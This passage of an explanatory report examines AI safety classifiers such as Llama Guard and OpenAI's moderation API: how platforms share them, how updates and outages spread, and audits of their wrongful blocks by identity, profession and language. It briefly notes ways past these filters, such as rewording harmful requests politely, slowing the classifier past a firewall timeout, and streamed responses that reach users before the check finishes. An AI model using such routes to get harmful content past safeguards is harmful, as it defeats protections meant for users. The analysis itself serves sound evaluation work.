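Newer training methods target this weakness. In *AdaGuard*, Lao, Wang and Guo (2026) trained classifiers on examples in which changing the policy or the behaviour changes whether the behaviour complies. Zentropi reports that CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 on the company's own test of how well a model follows a policy, up from 0.634 for its previous text model.

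Giving a custom policy to an older guard model is unlikely to work. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether Llama Guard models could tell if an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a supplied policy. Llama Guard 3 was right about 42% of the time and Llama Guard 2 about 58%. Their F1 scores suggest that Llama Guard 3 labeled nearly everything a violation and Llama Guard 2 almost nothing. Meta didn't train either model for this task, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a small change to one of their usual categories.

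### Do deployers change the defaults?

If most deployers leave the settings alone, they do little for users. Neither Liao's post nor OpenAI's guide includes figures on how many customers change a threshold, switch off a category or log flagged messages instead of blocking them. Cloudflare could presumably count them, because customers choose these settings on its gateway. OpenAI probably couldn't, because it returns the scores and developers decide in their own code what to do with them.

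Indirect evidence suggests that many small deployers keep the defaults. OpenAI's 2024 tutorial uses the overall flag to decide what to block, and the developer of the Brazilian support bot set a different threshold only after noticing a blocked message. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation APIs, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. They recommend that providers give better guidance on setting thresholds, which suggests that developers who want to change the defaults don't get enough help.

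Good guidance can also make products more alike. Baseten's page tells deployers to use the thresholds supplied with PolicyLM-1B. Using them is better than guessing 0.5, but all deployers who follow the advice and keep the default setting will have the same threshold.

A deployer can easily find out that a default threshold is too strict. If most of a product's refusals are wrong, someone who reads 50 blocked messages will notice within a few minutes. Deciding how far to raise the threshold is harder, because the deployer also needs to know which harmful messages would then get through, and those are rare in ordinary traffic.

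## How many products run the same classifier

The argument against sharing a classifier assumes that people encounter the same one in many products. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. The best evidence comes from companies that host or connect AI models for other businesses, because some of these platforms name the classifier they run for their customers.

### One copy, many customers

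Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, added guardrails to its AI Gateway in February 2025 (Liao, *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*, 2025). When a customer switches them on, Cloudflare runs the customer's messages through Llama Guard 3 on its own servers. The check stays the same whether OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek made the answering model. Liao presents this as a benefit because the safeguards built into those models differ.

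Liao wrote at the launch that Cloudflare planned to add other models to the feature. Eighteen months later, Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* still listed the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the classifier for all 13 harm categories. Cloudflare had added one more model, Prompt Guard 2, also made by Meta, to check for prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions). Customers can choose what happens to each category, but the page lists no other classifier.

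Cloudflare also sells a firewall that inspects prompts before they reach a customer's application. Radwan and Deschamps announced in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025) that the firewall would use Llama Guard 3 as well. The product is now called AI Security for Apps, and Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) says that IBM has chosen it for IBM's cloud customers. A chatbot on IBM's cloud could therefore refuse a prompt because a Meta model in Cloudflare's firewall flagged it.

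It isn't clear whether the firewall still runs Llama Guard. An older copy of Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* lists Llama Guard 3's 14 categories with Meta's own codes. A newer reference page, Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories*, lists six categories under new names and doesn't mention a model. The new list omits defamation, elections and specialised advice, and its hate category now includes content that promotes dishonesty or professional misconduct. Nothing in Llama Guard's list resembles that addition, so it seems more likely that Cloudflare changed the model or its instructions than that it only regrouped the old codes, although regrouping could account for most of the new list.

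Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, made a similar filter called Cortex Guard generally available in July 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). When a developer adds the setting "guardrails: true" to a request, Snowflake checks the model's response before the application receives it. According to Snowflake, the filter ran Llama Guard 2 at launch and worked with every model available through the same function. Snowflake's current documentation lists Llama Guard 3 as the filter, and the available models include versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so a company could switch from Claude to Gemini and keep the same guard.

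### Off unless someone turns it on

A platform can offer a classifier without every product built there using it. Snowflake's filter runs only if a developer adds the setting. To block prompts with Cloudflare's firewall, a customer has to buy an addition to the Enterprise plan, as Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* explains, then enable it and write a rule. Without a rule, the firewall labels every prompt but blocks none.

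It is harder to tell how many AI Gateway customers run Llama Guard. Liao describes guardrails as something customers enable in their settings. But Cloudflare's *Changelog* says of a newer way to call models that logging, caching, rate limiting and guardrails "are applied automatically", through a gateway that Cloudflare creates on first use. This probably means only that the gateway applies whatever settings it has, since the changelog doesn't say that a new gateway blocks any category. Taken literally, it would mean that Llama Guard runs for every developer who calls models this way.

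Other platforms also leave the filter off at first. QAnswer, which sells a question-answering system, builds Llama Guard 3 into its product, but the filter is disabled by default, according to QAnswer's *LLM Guardrails*. NVIDIA's toolkit includes a ready-made configuration that runs the company's own guard model and blocks unsafe content in 23 categories. However, NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* states that the configuration named "default" applies no safety checks. Databricks, a competitor of Snowflake, has built-in guardrails that send text to a general language model, such as a small version of GPT-5, and don't require a dedicated guard model. Customers can choose a different model.

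| Product | Classifier | If the customer changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Llama Guard 3 | Apparently no check |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Llama Guard 3 at launch, now unnamed | No check |
| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 2 at launch, now Llama Guard 3 | No check |
| QAnswer | Llama Guard 3 | No check |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA's own guard model, in one configuration | No check in the "default" configuration |
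| Databricks AI Gateway | A general language model | No check until the customer adds a guardrail |

Llama Guard appears four times in this table, but that is weak evidence of its market share because the table omits companies that don't name their classifier. Based on the last column, a deployer who never changes the settings on these platforms will probably have no guard, rather than the same guard as everyone else, so fewer products share a guard than a list of platforms suggests.

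The number of products that run the filter depends on how many customers turn it on, and they have reasons to do so. Snowflake recommends that every enterprise use Cortex Guard in its live products, and someone running a public chatbot may not want to explain why a free-text box had no filter.

A response may reach the user even if the customer has set its category to "block". According to a later copy of Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, this can happen when a product displays a response while the model is still writing it. On one of the gateway's two routes, Cloudflare checks the response and logs the verdict, but the user receives the whole text anyway. On the other, Cloudflare holds back the text until the check is finished. Llama Guard can still block the prompt on both routes.

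### What download counts leave out

Download counts in model libraries are a poor measure of how many products run a model. A platform could download Llama Guard once and run it for 1,000 customers' products, which would add only one to the count. A researcher's test script could add 1,000 by downloading a fresh copy on each of 1,000 runs, without any product using those copies.

Download counts also miss copies. QAnswer's default model, "the-qa-company/llama3-guard-8b-6bit", appears to be a compressed version of Llama Guard 3 that QAnswer published under its own name. Downloading that copy wouldn't add to the count for Meta's original. Compression can also change a model's probabilities slightly, so QAnswer's version and Cloudflare's may classify a borderline message differently even though both companies say they run Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's moderation model has no download count because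 nobody can download it.

Only Enterprise customers who pay extra can use the unsafe-topic check in Cloudflare's firewall. Cloudflare says that its network sees traffic from roughly 20% of the web, but that figure covers the whole network and doesn't measure how many sites use the check.

Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, from publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure, which comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service. One classifier can therefore operate at very large scale, though this one was used mostly on comments rather than chatbot prompts. The figure also counts requests, not products, and one busy newspaper can send many requests.

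A useful count would require sampling products and recording which classifier and version each one runs, which categories it blocks and at what threshold, and whether it checks prompts, responses or both. It would also require weighting products by traffic and finding out which ones people treat as alternatives.

The last part matters because someone whose question is wrongly blocked may try other products. If a share *s* of the alternatives run the same classifier with the same settings, and the person tries *k* of them at random, the chance that the classifier blocks the question in all of them is about *s*^*k*. The table shows how quickly this chance falls when *s* is small.

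| Share of alternatives with the same classifier and settings | Blocked in the next product | Blocked in the next three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% |

The argument that people have nowhere else to go is weak if the classifier's share is 10% and very strong if it is 90%. No one knows which row is closest to the truth. The overall share could also mislead, because people don't choose alternatives at random. If most makers of payroll software bought their chatbots from the same platform, a classifier with 5% of the market could still screen nearly every payroll question.

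The platforms could supply part of the count. Snowflake charges for the text that Cortex Guard reads, and the sample record in its launch post lists 651 tokens for the guard next to 503 for the model's answer. Snowflake's billing records should show which customers use the filter, and Cloudflare's stored settings should show the same for its gateway, but neither company has published a total. There may be no central record of the copies that deployers run on their own machines.

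Outsiders could try to estimate how many products share a classifier by comparing refusals. They might send many products the same few hundred harmless sentences that classifiers tend to misjudge, such as the Brazilian message about the time clock. Two products that refused the same unusual subset would probably share a classifier. Some fixed messages, such as Snowflake's "Response filtered by Cortex Guard", are even easier to trace if the deployer hasn't rewritten them. Refusals by the answering models would make the results less reliable, but even a rough survey of 100 products would be better than what exists now.

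### When the classifier changes

A platform can replace the classifier in all its customers' products at once. In July 2024, a developer who wrote "guardrails: true" got Llama Guard 2. The documentation indicates that the same line now selects Llama Guard 3, which adds three categories: defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. A chatbot's answer about a politician could therefore be allowed one month and blocked the next, even if the chatbot's developer hadn't changed the code.

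The new category names in Cloudflare's firewall could cause the opposite problem. Radwan and Deschamps show customers how to write a rule that matches the code S10, meaning hate. If the firewall now returns "HATE_AND_DISCRIMINATION" instead, that rule would match nothing, and the customer's filter would stop working without an error message. Cloudflare may well have converted the old rules or kept the old codes working for existing customers, but its reference page doesn't cover this.

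Perspective has the best-documented history of such changes, largely because researchers relied on it heavily. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full list of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) reports that the service had a mailing list for announcements, but that its maintainers said they could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

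Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of sentence openings from the web, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by a net 49%. Rescoring the same model outputs also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a Stanford benchmark.

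Because of the retraining, researchers couldn't compare results from different years. A website that hid any comment above a fixed score could have hidden far fewer comments of this kind from one day to the next. The retraining made Perspective more lenient on these texts, and some of the earlier flags were surely mistakes. An equally large change in the other direction would have caused many wrongful blocks on every site that used the service, and each site would have had to work out for itself that its own software was not to blame.

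Hartmann and colleagues see the same risk in OpenAI's moderation API, although it affects only developers who use the "latest" model name rather than the dated one.

In 29 of the papers, researchers also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that these uses can hide each other's errors. If the filter mistakes the word "gay" for an insult and removes harmless writing by gay people, the resulting model contains less information about them, but a toxicity score from the same classifier can't reveal the loss.

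Something similar could happen with Llama Guard, which Liao mentions the benchmark consortium MLCommons uses to evaluate the safety of AI models. If a deployer picks an answering model because it did well on a test that Llama Guard graded, and then adds Llama Guard as the filter, any kind of harmful answer that Llama Guard fails to recognise will both look safe in the test and pass the filter.

### When the classifier doesn't answer

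When Llama Guard fails to respond, Cloudflare's AI Gateway blocks the request if the customer has set at least one category to "block". If the customer only flags violations, the request goes through without a check.

A company that blocks only one category, such as child sexual exploitation, would still refuse every question during an outage, including one about a faulty time clock. These refusals would not be classifier errors, because the classifier would not have processed the questions.

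Blocking requests while the classifier is down probably adds few refusals in total. If the classifier were unavailable for one hour in a 30-day month, and requests arrived evenly, the outage would block 1 in 720 requests, or 0.14%. A classifier with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly refuse about 36 times as many if nearly all requests were harmless. But an outage affects every product on the gateway at once. If three products used separate systems that each failed for one random hour a month, the chance that all three would be down at a given moment would be about 1 in 373 million. If they shared a gateway that blocked requests during outages, the chance would be 1 in 720.

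Rewording the question or switching to another product on that gateway wouldn't help. Waiting would, but a user who sees a fixed refusal message has no reason to think so. Cloudflare describes the rule in its documents but doesn't say there how often it has blocked anyone, and a failure big enough to stop the classifier might also take down the rest of the gateway.

The same company can also run the same model without blocking everything. Radwan and Deschamps write that the firewall allows each analysis two seconds and then goes ahead with whatever checks have finished. If Llama Guard is late, the prompt presumably reaches the application without its result. This spares users a pointless refusal, but anyone who can slow the classifier down may get a harmful prompt past it.

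These outages spread through the platform rather than the model. Two companies that run Llama Guard 3 on their own servers will wrongly block the same sentences, but an outage at one doesn't affect the other.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for more capacity in February. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in its own mission.

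A site that still calls Perspective in January will get no score. Depending on how its code handles a missing score, it may block every comment, send them all to a human moderator, or let them all through unfiltered. Users have had at least ten months' notice, so most large publishers have presumably made other arrangements. Small sites whose developer left years ago are a bigger worry, and there is no public figure for how many still depend on the service.

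Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still check and compare old results. The archive can't score new comments, so the team also wants Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data.

Moving to another classifier won't necessarily remove Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the most widely used open alternative is Detoxify. Its makers trained it on data that Jigsaw had published for three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns of bias towards vulnerable minorities. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, so some sites will need a different alternative.

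If Cloudflare or Snowflake dropped Llama Guard, their customers would be better off than Perspective's users, because they could download the model and run it themselves. But they would need staff and hardware, which they often pay the platform to provide.

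## Which harmless requests get blocked

Wrongful blocks do the most harm when they repeatedly affect the same people. Several teams have looked for patterns in who is affected, mostly by comparing kinds of text, such as comments that mention gay people, film plots about Muslims or questions about legal practice. A flag counts as wrong only if somebody has labelled the text harmless, so every figure depends on who labelled it and what rules they applied.

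### Text about religion, race, disability and sexuality

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) ran about 568,000 texts through five systems: OpenAI's moderation API, a hosted copy of Llama Guard, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation service, and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. Four of the seven datasets held online comments and tweets that people had labelled for toxicity or hate. The other three were OpenAI's public test set, movie plots, and summaries of television episodes.

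A plot summary counted as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the television equivalent, so nobody had to label the summaries. This shortcut is sensible, since a summary is presumably suitable for 13-year-olds if the film itself is.

The team tagged each text with any of nine groups it related to, using existing human tags, word lists, and Wikipedia and IMDb categories. For each group they then calculated a ratio:

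speech suppression = (false positive rate for texts about the group) / (false positive rate for all texts).

A ratio of 2 means the classifier wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general. The overall rates were about 20% on comments for both OpenAI and Llama Guard, 3% on the plots, and 6% on OpenAI's test set.

| Texts about | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, plots and test set | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, plots and test set |
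|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

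Every group can have a ratio above 1, as in the second column, because the overall rate includes texts that mention no group.

Non-Christian religions are the only group with a ratio of 2 or more in all four columns. Proebsting and colleagues also ran a regression that held constant the other groups mentioned, the length of the text, the presence of slurs and the type of dataset. Texts about a non-Christian religion still had about three times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI's classifier and more than five times the odds of being wrongly flagged by Llama Guard.

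Some of this may be due to the choice of films. The non-Christian category includes films about Islam, Judaism and Buddhism, but also films about Satanism and voodoo, many of which are presumably horror. The choice of films may also have affected the ratio for men, the highest in the table. The team found films about men partly through Wikipedia's lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, and plots about kings are often violent. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless texts about men, but that was only 72 texts. The researchers accept that they can't attribute these flags to the group alone.

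Ratios can also be misleadingly high when the counts are small. In one set of short television summaries, the ratio for Christians was 78 because OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged one summary about them and almost no others.

The Jigsaw Bias dataset provided a cleaner test. It puts different identity words into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male", so any difference between groups must come from those words. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, and the classifier's ratio was essentially zero for most groups but 3.59 for LGBT terms.

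OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 79 of about 7,400 harmless phrases with LGBT terms, or 1%. Llama Guard, tested on the same set of phrases, wrongly flagged 4,859 with non-white terms. If about half of the 19,682 phrases in that group were harmless, as in the groups with published counts, its false positive rate was close to 50%. Yet Llama Guard's highest ratio, 1.75 for non-white people, was lower than OpenAI's ratio for LGBT terms. The ratio shows how unevenly a classifier errs, so a user also needs to know how often it errs.

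Perspective, the one of the five that is about to close, had the most even record. Its highest ratio in the combined results was 1.58. Proebsting and colleagues credit its makers' long work on the problem and take the result as evidence that other companies could reduce their own disparities.

### Different groups, different reasons

The category that a classifier wrongly assigns to a text varies with the group the text is about. Proebsting and colleagues found that, compared with other texts, the systems more often wrongly flagged texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about sexual orientation for sexual content. The last pattern applied to texts about straight people as well as LGBT people.

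A low overall ratio can hide such a pattern. Llama Guard wrongly flagged texts about disability less often than average in both kinds of data, but a disabled person who writes about their health could still get an irrelevant message about self-harm. The disability tag includes mental health terms such as "depression" and "anxiety", so some of these texts probably did mention self-harm in an acceptable way. In one text that OpenAI's classifier flagged, a person compared how well different tattoos had covered their scars and said they were looking for an artist to do another.

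The researchers also read 50 false positives from each system for each kind of data. Among the comments, 42 of the 50 from OpenAI's classifier were about politics, as were 26 of the 50 from Llama Guard. Among the plots and other longer texts, violence was the most common theme in OpenAI's false positives, appearing in 29 of 50.

Llama Guard's errors on the longer texts were harder to explain. The researchers found no violence, sex, politics or other sensitive theme in 34 of the 50. One was the plot of a cartoon in which a rival tries to spoil the teamwork of two racing drivers. In another, a grumpy zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park. Someone writing a children's story like these could hardly guess what caused the error or what to change.

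These results come from old versions of the classifiers. The Llama Guard prompt listed the six categories of the 2023 original. The OpenAI classifier had 11 categories, none for illicit acts, so it was evidently the one OpenAI replaced in September 2024. The team worked out the old classifier's unpublished thresholds by noting which scores produced a flag, and the threshold for violence was about 0.58. The newer classifier flagged the Brazilian time-clock message at 0.356, so OpenAI seems to have made the violence flag more sensitive, although the two models' scores may not be comparable.

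### Replying to hate

Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a homophobic message will probably paste in the message, which puts hateful words in a harmless request. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial moderation APIs on hate speech and found that the APIs flagged too much counter-speech, which often repeats the hate speech it challenges. The APIs also flagged too many slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed, and too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

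The team used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged.

| Dataset | OpenAI | Perspective | Amazon | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: indirect hate, partly machine-written | 5.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% | 39.1% |
| SBIC: stereotypes and indirect hate | 9.0% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 32.0% | 50.3% |
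| Civil Comments: longer comments | 17.1% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 20.4% | 58.4% |
| HateXplain: short, explicit posts | 41.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 61.2% | 76.8% |

OpenAI's false positive rate was seven times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen, and Perspective's was 35 times as high. A deployer who knows a classifier's rate on one dataset therefore knows little about how it will behave on another. Every service had difficulty with the short posts in HateXplain, so a deployer who switched to a rival would have helped the people who wrote them less than one might hope.

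Google's service had the highest rate on all four datasets. ToxiGen contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. It barely separated hateful texts from harmless ones here, and a program that searched for the word "Jewish" might give similar results.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the identity words were responsible by swapping paired terms within otherwise identical sentences. They wrote 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with one term for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group. They also estimated how much each word in a text contributed to its score. They concluded that the APIs often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. OpenAI had used artificial sentences to try to train this same association out of its first classifier.

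Some of the errors came from the thresholds. The services were often much better at ranking texts than at classifying them. On ToxiGen, for example, Perspective's verdicts were right only 62% of the time, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A deployer could improve such verdicts by moving the threshold. On this dataset, Perspective's threshold would need to be lower, which would catch more hate but also block more harmless texts. Google's service ranked such pairs correctly only 65% of the time, so no threshold would have made its verdicts accurate.

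### Equal treatment and correct treatment

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, took a different approach. They tested OpenAI's older classifier, Perspective, Google Cloud's service and one from the company Clarifai on comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, along with 1,147 political comments from Reddit. Their main measure, demographic parity, is the difference between the shares of comments flagged for two groups:

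gap = |share flagged for the minority group − share flagged for the majority group|.

Of the four classifiers, OpenAI's had the largest gaps: 3 percentage points for disability, 5 for ethnicity, 7 for gender and 13 for sexual orientation. Among comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the gap for sexual orientation rose to 17 points.

This measure doesn't account for whether the flags were correct. If people on the internet write more abuse about gay people than about straight people, even a perfect classifier would flag more comments about gay people and show a gap. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this by repeating the comparison for comments that described the group negatively, and OpenAI's classifier again had the largest gaps. But a negative comment can be harmless too, so these figures are weaker evidence of wrongful blocks than false positive rates are.

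Google's service scored as the fairest of the four, but it also flagged a much higher share of comments than the others. A classifier that flagged every comment would have a fairness gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that a service rarely blocks harmless texts. In Hartmann and colleagues' figures, Google's service was the most likely to block them.

The paper's findings on rewording are more useful to someone facing a refusal. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite every comment. After the rewriting, the share of comments that OpenAI's classifier flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and most of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe". Translating sentences into German and back changed the share by only about 5 points. For the other services, the rewriting changed the share by 5 to 17 points.

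All four services flagged a comment telling someone they were a bad man, but passed a version telling them they were not a good person. So a user who realises that the wording is the problem has a fair chance of getting a request through by putting it more politely, whether the request is harmless or harmful. When the researchers checked 300 harmful comments by hand after rewriting, only 35 had become harmless.

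### Questions from lawyers and bankers

People can also be blocked repeatedly because of their work. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including law, finance, education and cybersecurity. (It is separate from PolyGuard, the guard model.) For each rule extracted from the documents, a language model with few safeguards wrote a prompt that broke the rule, then a matching prompt on the same topic that complied with it. The harmless prompts are deliberately hard to classify because they use the vocabulary of the harmful ones.

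The paper's main results give F1 and recall for 19 guard models in each field, but not the false positive rate. Since the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the rate follows from the other two:

false positive rate = (2 × recall / F1) − 1 − recall.

Applying this to some of the most widely used models gives the approximate rates below.

| Field | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
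|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 92% | 73% | 67% | 3% |
| Finance | 74% | 49% | 47% | 1% |
| Education | 9% | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Cybersecurity | 10% | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Online communities | 12% | 13% | 23% | 49% |

For law, the paper's appendix also reports false positive rates directly, for seven sets of guidance from bodies such as the American Bar Association and the bars of California, Texas and Florida. The rates average 92%, 72%, 67% and 2% for the four models, close to the calculated figures. Llama Guard 4's rate ranged from 51% to 88% across the seven sets.

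On prompts based on the American Bar Association's guidance, Llama Guard 3 flagged 60% of those that complied and only 42% of those that broke a rule, so a lawyer would have been more likely to get a refusal for an ethical request than for an unethical one. Strictness alone does not explain these models' errors.

The most likely cause is the specialised advice category, which covers legal, financial and medical questions. The first Llama Guard didn't have this category, and its false positive rate in law was below 1% on all seven sets. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 all have it, and their false positive rates are very high in law and finance but much lower in education and cybersecurity, as we would expect if the category were responsible. Kang and colleagues don't test this explanation, which would require switching the category off and running the prompts again.

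If it is right, many of these flags aren't really malfunctions. Meta wrote a rule about legal advice, and the classifier applied it to prompts about legal practice. A law firm that wants an AI assistant should turn the category off, and can do so on a platform such as Cloudflare's. But a law firm that bought its assistant from a supplier may never see that setting.

WildGuard had nearly the opposite pattern. It almost never blocked harmless prompts about law or finance, but it flagged about half of those about online communities and more than a quarter of those about cybersecurity. Its taxonomy includes misinformation and harmful language, which often come up in discussions of what people may post, so it might flag a moderator's request for help explaining a forum's rules.

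A classifier can have a low false positive rate because it flags very little. Both versions of ShieldGemma had a false positive rate of 0% in law, but they caught less than 2% of the harmful prompts. OpenAI's current classifier wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of the harmless legal prompts and caught about 5% of the harmful ones. Its taxonomy has little to do with professional misconduct, so it flagged few prompts of either kind.

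A guard can also flag many more harmless requests when it checks the model's response along with the prompt. On five of the sets of legal guidance, the stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard flagged between 1% and 3% of harmless prompts when it checked them alone, and between 41% and 62% when it checked them together with a response. A deployer who tested it only on prompts would have missed most of these false positives.

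These prompts were all machine-written. A prompt that "reverses the intent" of a harmful one may involve forged evidence or fake filings far more often than a lawyer's normal work does, so the rates in a real law firm are probably lower. This is less likely to explain the differences between fields, because Kang and colleagues produced the prompts for all eight in the same way.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

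XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, tests for a simpler mistake. Its harmless prompts contain words that usually signal danger, like the question WildGuard's makers used about how to "kill" a computer program. A classifier will flag that question if it has learned to react to the word "kill" rather than to what the sentence means.

The benchmark is useful for finding such mistakes but too small for ranking good classifiers. Kang and colleagues point out that it has only a few hundred prompts because people had to write and label them by hand. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts of this kind would flag five out of 250 on average, but could easily flag two or nine by chance. Two classifiers that score 1% and 3% may therefore be equally good. The prompts have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them or on close imitations.

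*TRACE* took its harmless prompts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, which makes them more like ordinary traffic. It reports that Llama Guard 2 and both ShieldGemma models blocked far too much. For both prompts and responses, their false positive rates were much higher than their rates of missing harmful content. The reverse was true for Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard.

The result for Llama Guard 2 is plausible. Its F1 on prompts was 70%, lower than the 73% or so that a filter would have scored by blocking everything, since about 57% of the prompts were harmful. The result also fits the model's 92% rate on legal prompts.

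ShieldGemma's result in *TRACE* is suspicious. Its smallest version had an F1 of 49% on prompts, when tossing a coin would have scored about 53%. With that score and a false positive rate above its miss rate, it must have flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. Yet Harsh and colleagues found that the same version was the most precise of 14 guard models and missed more than half of harmful texts, and in Kang and colleagues' tests ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing about law. A classifier that does worse than a coin has usually been set up wrongly, which is easy to do with ShieldGemma because it expects one policy at a time and answers "Yes" when the text breaks that policy. Until someone repeats the test, the result isn't a good reason for a deployer to reject ShieldGemma for blocking too much.

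### Other languages

*TRACE* tested 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese, and 17 got a higher F1 in Chinese, but this doesn't mean that Chinese speakers get fewer wrongful refusals. Even Llama Guard 2, which Meta made for English, scored 75% in Chinese and 69% in English. A more likely explanation is that harmful prompts made up a larger share of the Chinese half. That would raise the F1 of any model that flags many prompts, even one that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

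False positive rates are more informative, and they aren't always lowest in English. On Meta's test, Llama Guard 4 had a lower rate in seven other languages than in English because it flagged both harmful and harmless content less often in those languages. A Brazilian customer may be less likely than an American to be wrongly blocked by Llama Guard 4, but may still be blocked every time they use an idiom that the classifier takes literally.

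Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that typical features of African-American English correlate more strongly with hate-speech labels than typical features of white Americans' English. A classifier trained on such labels may treat the dialect itself as a warning sign. It would then wrongly block more requests from people who write in that dialect, whatever they asked about, and they could avoid this only by writing differently.

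### Mistakes and disagreements

Some of the errors these audits counted are open to dispute. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 comments that OpenAI's classifier had wrongly flagged and found biased statements about a named group, such as Muslims or Mexicans, in 23 of them. For Llama Guard, they found such statements in 18 of 50. The datasets' annotators had labelled all of these comments harmless, but many deployers would want to block the biased ones.

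Claude's results show how much a classifier's error rate depends on its rules. Claude wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless comments, three times the rate of OpenAI's classifier. But its prompt included a rule to block "Harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories", while the people who labelled the comments had looked for toxicity and hate. They would have labelled an angry comment full of false claims about an election as harmless, even though it broke Claude's rules. Of the 50 Claude errors that the researchers read, 35 were political.

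Three different problems can appear as false positives in a benchmark. The label may be wrong, in which case the classifier was right. The classifier may be applying a rule that the benchmark doesn't have, as Llama Guard probably did with legal advice. Or it may have misread the text, as OpenAI's classifier did with the time clock. Retraining is the main remedy for misreadings, but a deployer can often fix an unwanted rule by changing a setting.

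Published false positive rates count all three, so they probably overstate how often classifiers misread text.

A lawyer whose question breaks a rule against legal advice is as stuck as a payroll clerk whose request is misread because its verb has two meanings. The difference between a policy and a misreading matters when products share a classifier. Products that share one but set their own rules can treat legal advice differently, but they will all still misread the verb.

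### A million prompts

When harmful prompts are rare, most refusals can be wrong. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 prompts, 0.5% of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. The classifier would block 4,000 harmful prompts and 39,800 harmless ones, so about 91% of the refusals would be wrong.

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,000 | 4,000 |
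| Harmless | 995,000 | 39,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 43,800 |

Only 4,000 of the 43,800 flags are correct, so precision is about 9%. Even if half of the wrong flags were labelling mistakes or policy differences, the remaining misreadings would outnumber the correct flags by about five to one. For half of the refusals to be correct, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%, a tenth of its current rate.

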